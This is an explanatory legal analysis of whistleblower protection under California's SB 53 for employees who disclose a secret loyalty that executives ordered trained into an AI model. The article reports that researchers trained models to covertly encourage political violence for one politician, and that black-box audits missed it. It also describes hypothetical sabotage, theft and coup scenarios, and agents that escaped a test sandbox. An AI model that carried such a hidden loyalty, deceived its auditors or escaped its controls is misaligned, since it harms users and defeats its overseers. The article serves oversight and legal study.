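# Does California's SB 53 protect an employee who discloses a hidden AI loyalty ordered by company leaders?

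## What is a hidden loyalty, and how could a company's leaders order one?

A hidden loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately trains into an AI model so that it advances a particular actor's interests without users, operators or auditors knowing. Researchers usually call this a "secret loyalty" and call the person or group it serves the "principal", or beneficiary. SB 53, California's law on developers of the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects certain employees who disclose either a danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk" or a breach of the law's transparency duties. Whether it would protect an employee who discloses a hidden loyalty ordered by company leaders depends largely on what the loyalty makes the model do.

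Developers train a language model rather than writing its behavior line by line. They first run it over an enormous body of text (pre-training), then adjust it with smaller sets of examples and feedback (post-training). Whoever picks those examples shapes what the model does, and could use them to give it a hidden loyalty.

"Loyalty" is a metaphor here and implies nothing about feelings. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define it in measurable terms. Under some private condition, the altered model is more likely than the unaltered one to produce outputs that favor the beneficiary, and outside that condition it is not. Definitions differ on whether intent is required. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, require only that the model's outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests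 and that nobody has disclosed this. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, in summarizing their paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. This stricter definition is the useful one for an employee who has received an order, since an order presupposes intent.

Kwon and colleagues classify models with hidden loyalties on two dimensions. The first is how widely the loyalty activates. At the narrow end, the attacker fixes a trigger, such as a password. At the wide end, the model assesses every context for a chance to help the beneficiary. The second is how freely the model chooses its actions, from a single act the attacker specified in advance to whatever the model itself selects. A model can be high on one dimension and low on the other. For example, a password might unlock open-ended scheming, or a model might apply one crude slant in every conversation.

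### What a hidden loyalty is not

A company that trains its assistant to recommend the company's own products, and says so in its terms of service or its model spec (the document in which a developer describes intended behavior), is setting product policy. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties like this one, but that secret loyalties escape all three by design. The same behavior can therefore be product policy or a hidden loyalty, depending on what the company discloses. Deciding how much disclosure is enough will not always be easy. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, regard the boundary between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" as already blurred in human organizations, such as news networks with editorial policies and social media companies with moderation rules.

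A backdoor is a hidden association between a trigger and a response. For example, a model might produce insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the response during training. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* contrasts this with a hidden loyalty in the full sense, in which the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out how to serve it when an occasion arises. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mainly to the model's capability, because the method of tampering with training data may be identical. They think a technique that produces a simple bias in today's models could produce strategic scheming in a stronger one. An employee who sees only the training data may therefore be unable to tell how serious the result will be.

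Models also absorb slants from their training text that nobody intended. This accidental bias is different from a hidden loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne consider a systematic political slant the least worrying form of tampering, since evaluators can expose it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics. But even a mild slant counts as a hidden loyalty if someone deliberately trained it into the model to benefit an identifiable party and concealed it.

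### Why leaders are a special threat

The best-known work on the danger, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI project the most likely beneficiary of a secret loyalty, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. Banerjee and Aarne instead consider nation-states the most likely attackers and rate insiders "moderately likely", though they single out executives for particular scrutiny.

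The two reports agree that senior leaders have advantages in planting a hidden loyalty. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it takes inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than the public text they use for pre-training. A foreign spy has to steal that access, whereas senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can justify unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would otherwise catch them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the same threat, adds that executives can use versions of a model without the usual safety limits, and that their jobs will be among the last to disappear once AI takes over AI research.

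Leaders' rank also helps them hide such an order. A chief executive's order arrives through the same channels as every other instruction, and it need not state its purpose. One team might get a request for new training conversations, and another might hear that a deadline leaves no time for an audit. Each request looks like ordinary work to the person who carries it out. Criminal law gives little guidance. Banerjee and Aarne expect that prosecutors would use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, in cases that involve no foreign government. As far as they know, no court has tested it on employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

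In April 2025, Forethought judged that inserting a hidden loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because training a model to deceive took so much technical work. An employee can disclose a loyalty only because it is so hard to insert one unnoticed. Forethought expected this difficulty to fade as AI systems take over AI research, because a chief executive could then direct those systems to do the whole job, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty to the next.

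*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also expects attackers to work through automated researchers, which could make them easier to catch. The attacker must tell the automated researcher what to do in something close to plain language, so a company could monitor the messages that people send to such systems. Auditors could also test the plausible beneficiaries of a hidden loyalty one by one, since there are perhaps only 25 high-priority names. Both methods are useful against a rogue engineer but less so against leaders who, according to the essay, can bypass monitoring.

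### What researchers have built

Researchers have shown that at least a narrow version of such behavior can be trained into a model. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published an experiment on three models from Qwen-2.5, an openly available family of language models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They trained each model to encourage users toward extreme acts, including political violence, when a user showed extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. In all other conversations, the model was meant to remain a standard assistant.

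On 200 new conversations that met the condition, all three model sizes showed the loyal behavior at about the same rate (70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0%). The models behaved normally at least 97.5% of the time when the condition was absent, and at least 99% of the time when a different politician stood to gain. A second AI model scored the conversations. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 sampled conversations, and all five errors were false alarms, so the rates of about 70% are probably a little high.

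Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with black-box methods, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Five of these methods were static, meaning they used prompts written in advance. For example, a prompt might ask the model outright about its loyalties or supply the opening words of a confession for it to continue. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge. When the auditor did not know the beneficiary, the detection rate was 0% for every method and every model, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation set the behavior off. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result on the three main models was 17%, from direct questioning of the middle-sized one.

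Petri, an automated auditing agent that improvises whole conversations, did little better. It distinguished altered from unaltered models only when given both the beneficiary and the condition, and even then imperfectly. Human labelers judged that the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of these audits. An auditor who tests for a particular loyalty with sufficiently leading prompts may therefore find one that nobody planted.

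Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed their planted examples with ordinary conversations, so that the planted examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total, and the loyalty still activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of cases. They gave another AI model 100 random transcripts from each mixture and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. Of the transcripts with the highest rating, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 were planted, in that order. Lamerton and Roger regard this kind of monitoring as a primary line of defense, since a single flagged example can be enough to start an investigation. The counts are tiny, though, and they measure how often an alarm was right, not how many planted examples the monitor missed. Banerjee and Aarne describe earlier research on a better-disguised attack, in which even a monitor with exact information about how the attack worked failed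 to filter out the planted data. When company leaders order the loyalty, the people who commissioned the data may also decide who inspects it.

The study has other considerable limits. The models were small and open, far from the largest commercial systems, and the loyalty was narrow on both dimensions, involving one kind of user, one politician and one kind of encouragement. It also weakened in unfamiliar settings. In Petri's conversations, the models trained on diluted data showed the behavior in 0% to 3% of cases. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings, though they think these may succeed where their own methods failed.

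Nobody has settled how much harder a broad loyalty would be to train. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* predicts that a general goal needs far more training data than a trigger. Lamerton and Roger's results fit this prediction, since a simple backdoor reached 100% activation after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach roughly 70%. A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that large models already know who the powerful actors are and what they want, so little remains to teach. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* starts with Lamerton and Roger's models and tries to widen the range of actions those models consider.

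### The Grok 4 episode

A deployed commercial model has already shown related behavior. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. When he asked for a one-word answer on whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". In another user's run, Grok 4 looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the model ran similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

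xAI's instructions to the model did not mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for his views when asked for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance that nobody intended this. On 13 July xAI said the behavior was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". Two days later it gave much the same explanation as Willison. It said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align with the company. xAI then added an instruction that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

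That explanation comes from the company, but the public evidence does not contradict it, and nothing in that evidence points to an order. The behavior was not hidden either, since anyone who opened the model's displayed reasoning could read the searches. Grok 4 shows what favoring one person's views can look like in a widely used product. An outsider who saw only the answers could not have told whether an accident or an instruction caused them. If there had been an instruction, an employee who received it would have known.

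### Six test cases

In each of the following hypothetical cases, the leaders of an AI company order staff to train a hidden loyalty into a model, and an employee learns of the order.

- In the product bias case, the company's assistant quietly favors the leader's companies and opinions. A user who asks about a rival product, or about a dispute in which the leader has taken sides, receives a slanted answer that reads like a neutral one.
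- In the election case, the assistant nudges voters toward the leader's preferred candidate. It does so through emphasis, tone and choice of facts in everyday conversations about politics.
- In the incitement case, the model encourages users with extreme views to commit violence that would help the leader's candidate. With everyone else it behaves as an ordinary assistant, much as Lamerton and Roger's models did.
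- In the code sabotage case, a coding model plants weaknesses in the software of customers whom the leader has chosen, and writes sound code for the rest. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a similar scheme, with Chinese intelligence operatives in place of the company's own leaders.
- In the agent theft case, AI agents (models that carry out tasks through other software) have access to accounts, and they divert money or extort people for the leader's benefit. Nobody directs each act.
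- In the government system case, a model at work in public or military systems puts the leader's wishes above lawful commands. Forethought describes the military version, in which the systems pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for someone outside the chain of command.

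## Which disclosures does SB 53 protect, and whose?

An employee who learns of such an order could tell a manager, a government office or a reporter, but SB 53 protects only some of these disclosures, and only by some employees. The rules, in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code (free to read in full on FindLaw), apply to any "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for disclosing certain information to certain recipients, or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure.

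Two kinds of information qualify:

- A danger disclosure reveals that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable chance that a single incident, in which a model does one of three listed things, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.
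- A violation disclosure reveals that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency duties, which concern published safety protocols, reports on new models, incident notices and truthful statements.

An employee who makes a danger disclosure does not have to point to a broken law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called this a "very bold new step". San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) cites older precedents, including federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws that protect workers who report hazards that break no law, and a California statute that does the same for unsafe patient care. The change still matters at AI companies, because an order to build a hidden loyalty could be dangerous without being clearly illegal.

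For either kind of disclosure, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the danger or the violation. An employee who turns out to be wrong is therefore still protected if the belief was objectively reasonable.

Commentators disagree about how generous this standard is. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, calls it friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that a good-faith concern is not enough, because an employee would have to show a foreseeable and material risk. The standard is lenient in requiring only a reasonable belief, but demanding in that the belief must cover every element of "catastrophic risk."

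The leniency also applies only to the content of the disclosure. Section 1107.1 regulates frontier developers and protects covered employees, but it makes no allowance for reasonable mistakes about who belongs to either group. Employees who wrongly think that their company has trained a large enough model, or that their job makes them covered employees, would probably have no claim under this section, even if their concerns are sound.

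### Who may receive a disclosure

The law lists four recipients: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Luskin thinks it is unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This probably makes little difference. The federal Attorney General is a federal authority anyway, and SB 53 elsewhere requires the Attorney General to report every year to California's Legislature and Governor on covered employees' disclosures, which is plainly a task for a state officer. Whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" is less clear. The statute does not define the term, and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI raise the question.

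Section 1107.1 does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this is true even when the danger is extreme and imminent. The section also would not protect an employee who warned the customers whose software was weakened in the code sabotage case. The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that collects incident reports under SB 53, is not on the section's list of protected recipients either.

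The two internal recipients are of limited use when company leaders gave the order. If a covered employee objects to the executive who gave it, the company may not retaliate, because the executive has authority over the employee, but the executive already knows about the loyalty. Disclosure to a colleague is protected only if the colleague is a covered employee with power to act on it, so telling a fellow engineer on the same project would probably not qualify.

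Large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. This exception covers a report that accuses an officer or director of ordering a hidden loyalty, but only if the employee makes that accusation. If an engineer reports suspicious training data without knowing who wanted it, the leader who ordered it could read the report.

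The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few employees may use the process, and nothing explicitly forbids them to try. Employees need only good faith to use the internal process, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but thinly supported suspicion could therefore use the process as the law intends and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished them.

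Outside the company, a covered employee can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline about either a danger or a violation. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the external channels for having no confidentiality requirement. This seems too pessimistic, at least for the hotline. The Attorney General must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The state may still pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

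### Critical safety incidents are not a protected category

SB 53 defines four types of "critical safety incident", including unauthorized modification of a model's weights that results in harm. Some accounts of the law treat these incidents as the only things an employee may report. San Francisco Public Press, for example, wrote that the law protects whistleblowers for only four types of incident, three of which require that injury or death has already occurred. Its comparison table therefore doesn't credit SB 53 with protecting reports made before harm.

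The text does not support this reading. Section 1107.1(a) does not mention critical safety incidents, and a danger disclosure concerns a risk, which can exist before anyone gets hurt. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law protected employees who speak up before harm occurs, he answered, "I think it would be before or after." Critics replied that this is true only of catastrophes. They are right about danger disclosures, and this limit is serious, but it concerns the size and type of danger rather than timing.

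Critical safety incidents still affect the employee in two ways. SB 53 defines covered employees by their responsibility for the risk of such incidents, and it requires frontier developers to report the incidents. A developer must notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident and, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer that fails to report breaks SB 53, so an employee who discloses the failure makes a violation disclosure and, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, in effect reports the incident too. An employee can usually do this only after harm has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

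### Two sets of definitions

SB 53 defines its main terms twice, once in the Business and Professions Code for the transparency duties and once in section 1107 of the Labor Code for the protection of employees. The two sets are nearly identical, but a few differences affect employees, based on a comparison of FindLaw's copy of section 1107 with AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the whole act.

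| | Labor Code (protection of employees) | Business and Professions Code (transparency duties) |
|---|---|---|
| Models that can create a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident | Any foundation model | Frontier models only |
| Harm that makes unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, model weights a critical safety incident | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury |
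| Definition of "property" | None | Tangible or intangible property |

A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A typical frontier developer will also have many smaller foundation models.

Suppose a frontier developer's leaders put a loyalty into a small coding model that the company sells alongside its flagship. A covered employee could make a danger disclosure about the small model if the danger were large enough and of the right type. A violation disclosure would be much harder, because the duties to publish a safety framework, report incidents and speak truthfully about catastrophic risk all concern frontier models. Leaders who wanted to avoid the transparency duties would therefore have a reason to choose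 the smaller model, though it may also be able to do less damage.

The two codes' definitions also differ on property loss, with a similar effect. If somebody tampers with a frontier model's weights and customers lose valuable data but nobody is injured, this is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code but not, on that ground alone, under the Business and Professions Code. The developer therefore need not report it. But employees whose job is to prevent such tampering are covered employees, even if the only harm they guard against is financial.

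The Labor Code does not define "property," so parties could dispute whether the word covers data and other intangible things. Section 1107 expressly borrows three definitions from the Business and Professions Code, and "property" is not among them. A company could argue that the Legislature left it out deliberately. An employee could answer that nothing suggests the Legislature wanted the word to have two meanings in the same act.

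### Is the engineer a covered employee?

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition leaves out contractors, whom earlier drafts of the bill included, and outside evaluators, who might well be the people to discover a hidden loyalty. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that AI companies can use non-disclosure agreements to stop evaluators from taking their concerns to a regulator.

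According to the Institute for Law & AI, a broad reading of the definition could include a substantial share of a company's staff. Anyone who works on information security, for instance, helps address the risk that an intruder will steal model weights and cause a loss of property. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute considers the question open and thinks a court may have to decide it, but it expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered.

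Some of the act's text supports a broad reading of the definition. The definition refers to responsibilities, not job titles or teams, and it lists "assessing, managing, or addressing" as alternatives, of which "addressing" is a loose word. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. However, San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts protected any employee and that lawmakers replaced this wording in the first days of September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that the sponsors wanted to balance public protection against companies' fear of losing trade secrets if too many people could claim protection. Section 1107.1 also mentions "employees who are not covered employees", so the definition must exclude some employees. Together, these points make the Institute's middle position the most plausible.

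An engineer whose manager tells them to add several thousand new conversations to a post-training run may or may not be a covered employee. On the narrow reading, the engineer is covered only if they belong to the safety team. On the broad reading, coverage depends largely on their ordinary duties. An engineer who trains models to be candid with their overseers helps to address the risk that a model will deceive its developer, which is one of the four incidents. An engineer who improves the model's French or formats data files has a much weaker claim. Security staff easily qualify on the broad reading and may notice an executive's unusual access, but they might never see the training data.

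Company documents may help show whether a particular employee is covered. Every frontier developer must notify its covered employees of their rights. It can do so with workplace notices, including equivalents for new and remote staff, or by sending each covered employee a written notice once a year and obtaining an acknowledgment. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide who its covered employees are. An engineer's signed acknowledgment is therefore good evidence that the employer considers them covered, though a missing notice would not prove the opposite.

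However, leaders could give the work to an engineer with no safety duties, and SB 53 would protect that person's disclosure of the danger only on the broadest reading. The engineer could still tell a covered colleague, who could then disclose the danger with SB 53's protection, since section 1107.1 requires reasonable cause and does not mention first-hand knowledge. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law for passing on the information.

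### The fallback: Labor Code 1102.5

That general law is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees in any industry who disclose what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or a failure to comply with a local, state or federal rule. Section 1107.1(j) preserves this protection and specifically mentions employees other than covered employees who report violations of SB 53. Ganz and Koch therefore agree with the Institute for Law & AI that every employee of a frontier developer can report a breach of SB 53. Whether an engineer is a covered employee matters mainly for disclosures of danger, where the company may have broken no law.

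Section 1102.5 is in some respects stronger than SB 53's own provisions. It protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, and to any public body conducting an investigation or hearing. According to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a law firm's guide, it also protects an employee whom the company only suspects of having reported something. A report counts even if making it was part of the employee's job, which would help an in-house auditor who finds planted training data and tells a supervisor.

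Under both sections, the employee must first show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Under section 1102.5, but not section 1107.1, the law also presumes retaliation if the employer punishes the employee within 90 days of the report.

Section 1107.1 lets a court award attorney's fees to a successful employee and order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Luskin criticizes it for not spelling out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can generally recover all three, as well as reinstatement and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. SB 53 lets employees combine its remedies with those of other state laws. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that a $10,000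 penalty would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but thinks the prospect of a lawsuit for damages might.

For an engineer who has received an order, sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 differ most on refusal. Section 1107.1 protects only disclosure, so it doesn't protect an engineer who declines to train the loyalty, tells nobody why, and loses the job, even if the model would have been catastrophically dangerous. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, rule or regulation. The guide links the reasonable-belief test to disclosures and describes refusal as refusal to do something illegal, so an engineer who refuses in the mistaken belief that the order is unlawful may have less protection than one who reports it in the same belief. An engineer who objects in writing to a supervisor and explains which law the order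 would break can rely on the protections for both disclosure and refusal.

Section 1102.5 is a limited fallback because it protects only disclosures about reasonably suspected violations of law. In the agent theft case, the model is meant to steal or extort, so an employee should easily find a law that the plan would break. In the code sabotage case, the hacking statutes are the obvious candidates, although it is unclear whether the main federal one covers insiders with legitimate access. The product bias case is less clear. The employee might argue that selling a secretly slanted assistant as neutral deceives consumers, but would need a reasonable basis for thinking that a particular law forbids it.

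While the bill was pending, however, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that existing law already covered whistleblowing about AI safety. Their letter appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a summary for members of the Assembly. The groups favored existing law's focus on illegal acts because everyone then knows which reports qualify, whereas reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a danger. The uncertainty over "catastrophic risk" gives this argument some force. But the focus on illegal acts also means that an employee who reports a lawful danger has no protection under section 1102.5. The Institute for Law & AI thinks novel AI risks often fall into this gap.

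Section 1102.5 does not override protections for genuine trade secrets, so an engineer who copies confidential training files to prove the case takes a greater legal risk than one who describes them to the Attorney General. Employees may also have a claim outside the statutes, since California courts allow suits over dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin argues that this claim gives employees of AI companies significant rights without the burdens that SB 53 imposes.

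### Where the law stands

The Governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and its text is Chapter 138 of that year's statutes. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update it. The act was still in place in late 2026. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists it among the state AI laws in force since 1 January 2026. In October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, grouped it with newer laws in New York and Illinois. No court appears to have interpreted section 1107.1, so any reading of "covered employee" is a prediction of how courts will interpret the term.

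It is uncertain which companies SB 53 covers, because the act creates no official list. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies may well qualify. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic described SB 53 as governing systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic" and named Google DeepMind and Microsoft as other frontier labs. xAI may also count as a large developer, because SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies under common control. Musk's other businesses could push xAI over the $500 million threshold if he controls them in the sense the act requires. If xAI is not a large developer, its employees can still make danger and violation disclosures, but the company need not run an anonymous internal process or publish a safety framework.

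In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still treated which companies such laws should cover as one of the choices facing California at the start of implementation. The Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend changes to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the Legislature would have to make any changes.

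From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish yearly, anonymized information about covered employees' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. These publications should provide the first official evidence of whether employees use the channels. Employees may be reluctant to do so. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the organization that ran the survey, and he and Ganz do not give the number of respondents. They add that the Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

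The main threat to SB 53 comes from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the U.S. Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a court or Congress could displace one. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 two House members from opposite parties released a draft bill that would bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

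By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal government body and a frontier developer. In the government system case, a company might therefore argue that the secrecy terms of a military contract override an employee's right to disclose.

If Congress passed a ban like the one in the House draft, employees would probably lose SB 53's protection for disclosing dangers. They would also lose protection for reporting breaches of the law's transparency duties if those duties no longer bound the company. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive because it applies to every industry and does not target AI. If it did survive, an engineer could still report an order to steal, hack or defraud.

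## Could the harm reach the size the law requires?

An employee who makes a danger disclosure must reasonably believe that the danger results from a catastrophic risk, a term that sets a high minimum for the harm. Section 1107 of the Labor Code defines it as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the company's building, storing, using or releasing a foundation model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which, roughly, the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

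Summaries of the law can mislead on these elements. Goodwin, a law firm, writes of risks that "could cause" the harm and of "property damage". That wording could leave out a developer that contributes to the harm without being its main cause, and property that is lost but not damaged. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists chemical or biological weapons as an alternative to the thresholds for deaths and dollar losses, but the statute requires harm of the full size whatever the model does.

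### Foreseeable, material, contributing

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable". In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack the previous July, in which hundreds of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint's caption cites unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53, but the argument probably applies to SB 53 as well, making a harm foreseeable if the developer knew what the model could do and how weak the safeguards were.

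A hidden loyalty ordered by leaders fits this element more easily than an accident does, because the leaders intend the behavior, though they may not foresee its scale. An order to weaken the software of chosen customers shows that harm is foreseeable, but whether the harm could exceed $1 billion depends on who those customers are and what their software controls. If the leaders choose only 40 customers, the average property loss must exceed $25 million to pass that threshold.

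The statute also doesn't define "material" or set a minimum probability. The threshold applies to the harm that would occur, not to that harm multiplied by its probability. A 5% chance of a $2 billion loss is therefore a risk of harm above the threshold, even though the expected loss is only $100 million, while a certain loss of $900 million falls below it. A court would probably treat a 5% chance as material and a one-in-a-million chance as immaterial, but nobody can say with confidence where between them the line falls.

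"Materially contribute" is the easiest element for the employee to show. The developer's activities must contribute materially to the harm, but other people may contribute too. If criminals find a weakness that the model planted and use it to wreck a company's systems, the developer has still contributed by training and deploying the model. The contribution might be immaterial if that company's software already had a dozen similar holes. SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only where the model did not materially contribute, so the exclusion adds little to this element.

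### Counting people

The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, counted together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would qualify. Harm to people is not combined with property damage, so an incident that kills 40 people and destroys property worth $900 million meets neither threshold. The act does not define "serious injury," and whether the term includes psychological injury is an open question.

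### What counts as property

Intangible property probably counts toward the harm an employee must show. A company could argue that only physical property counts, because SB 53 expressly includes intangible property only for the transparency duties. But Section 1107.2, in the Labor Code chapter that protects employees, says that a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. Shares are intangible, so this exclusion would be pointless if the chapter covered only physical property. Theft and extortion are also among the acts that can create a catastrophic risk, and they usually target money, most of which exists as intangible bank balances.

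The broader reading is therefore better, but even under it, not every financial loss is a loss of property. Because there are no rulings on SB 53, the table gives the most plausible result for each kind of loss.

| Loss | If property means physical things only | If property includes intangible things |
|---|---|---|
| Machines or buildings physically destroyed | Counts | Counts |
| Money taken from accounts | Doubtful | Counts |
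| Data permanently erased | Doubtful | Counts |
| Cost of restoring damaged systems | Counts only for repairs to hardware | Probably counts, as a measure of the damage |
| Data copied while the owner keeps the original | Does not count | Arguable, strongest for trade secrets |
| Sales lost during an outage | Does not count | Doubtful |
| Fall in share price | Does not count | Does not count |

Lost sales matter most because they often make up a large part of the cost of a cyberattack. California courts tend to distinguish them from harm to property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the state's Supreme Court held that a former employee who sent mass emails to Intel's staff had not committed a trespass against its computers, because the messages neither damaged the machines nor impaired how they worked. The time staff lost reading them was not an injury to that property. In 2019 the same court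 refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue in negligence for purely economic losses. Neither case involved SB 53, but both would help a company argue that lost income doesn't count toward the total.

The employee could answer that a firm whose customers leave for good has lost property, because another part of the Business and Professions Code describes a business's goodwill, meaning the expectation that customers will keep coming back, as property. But goodwill is part of what makes a company valuable to its shareholders, and the Legislature chose not to count a fall in that value. The employee could also argue that computers nobody can use are temporarily lost. The lawsuit against OpenAI relies on a similar idea. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the suit accuses the company of impeding Californians' use of their property by disrupting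 local organizations and services. However, nuisance law covers interference with the use of property, whereas SB 53 requires damage or loss.

### Two real disasters

Neither of the following events involved an AI model, but both show how far a headline figure can be from a property loss.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the Fortune 500's direct losses, excluding Microsoft's, at $5.4 billion. To pass the threshold, nearly a fifth of that sum would have to be damage to or loss of property, and it is not obvious that it was. The computers worked again once technicians removed one bad file. Delta Air Lines told investors that the outage cost it about $380 million in revenue, mainly through refunds and compensation for canceled flights, and about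 $170 million in extra expenses, such as reimbursing passengers and paying crews. None of this is plainly a property loss. CrowdStrike's share price also fell sharply, but that loss would not count under SB 53.

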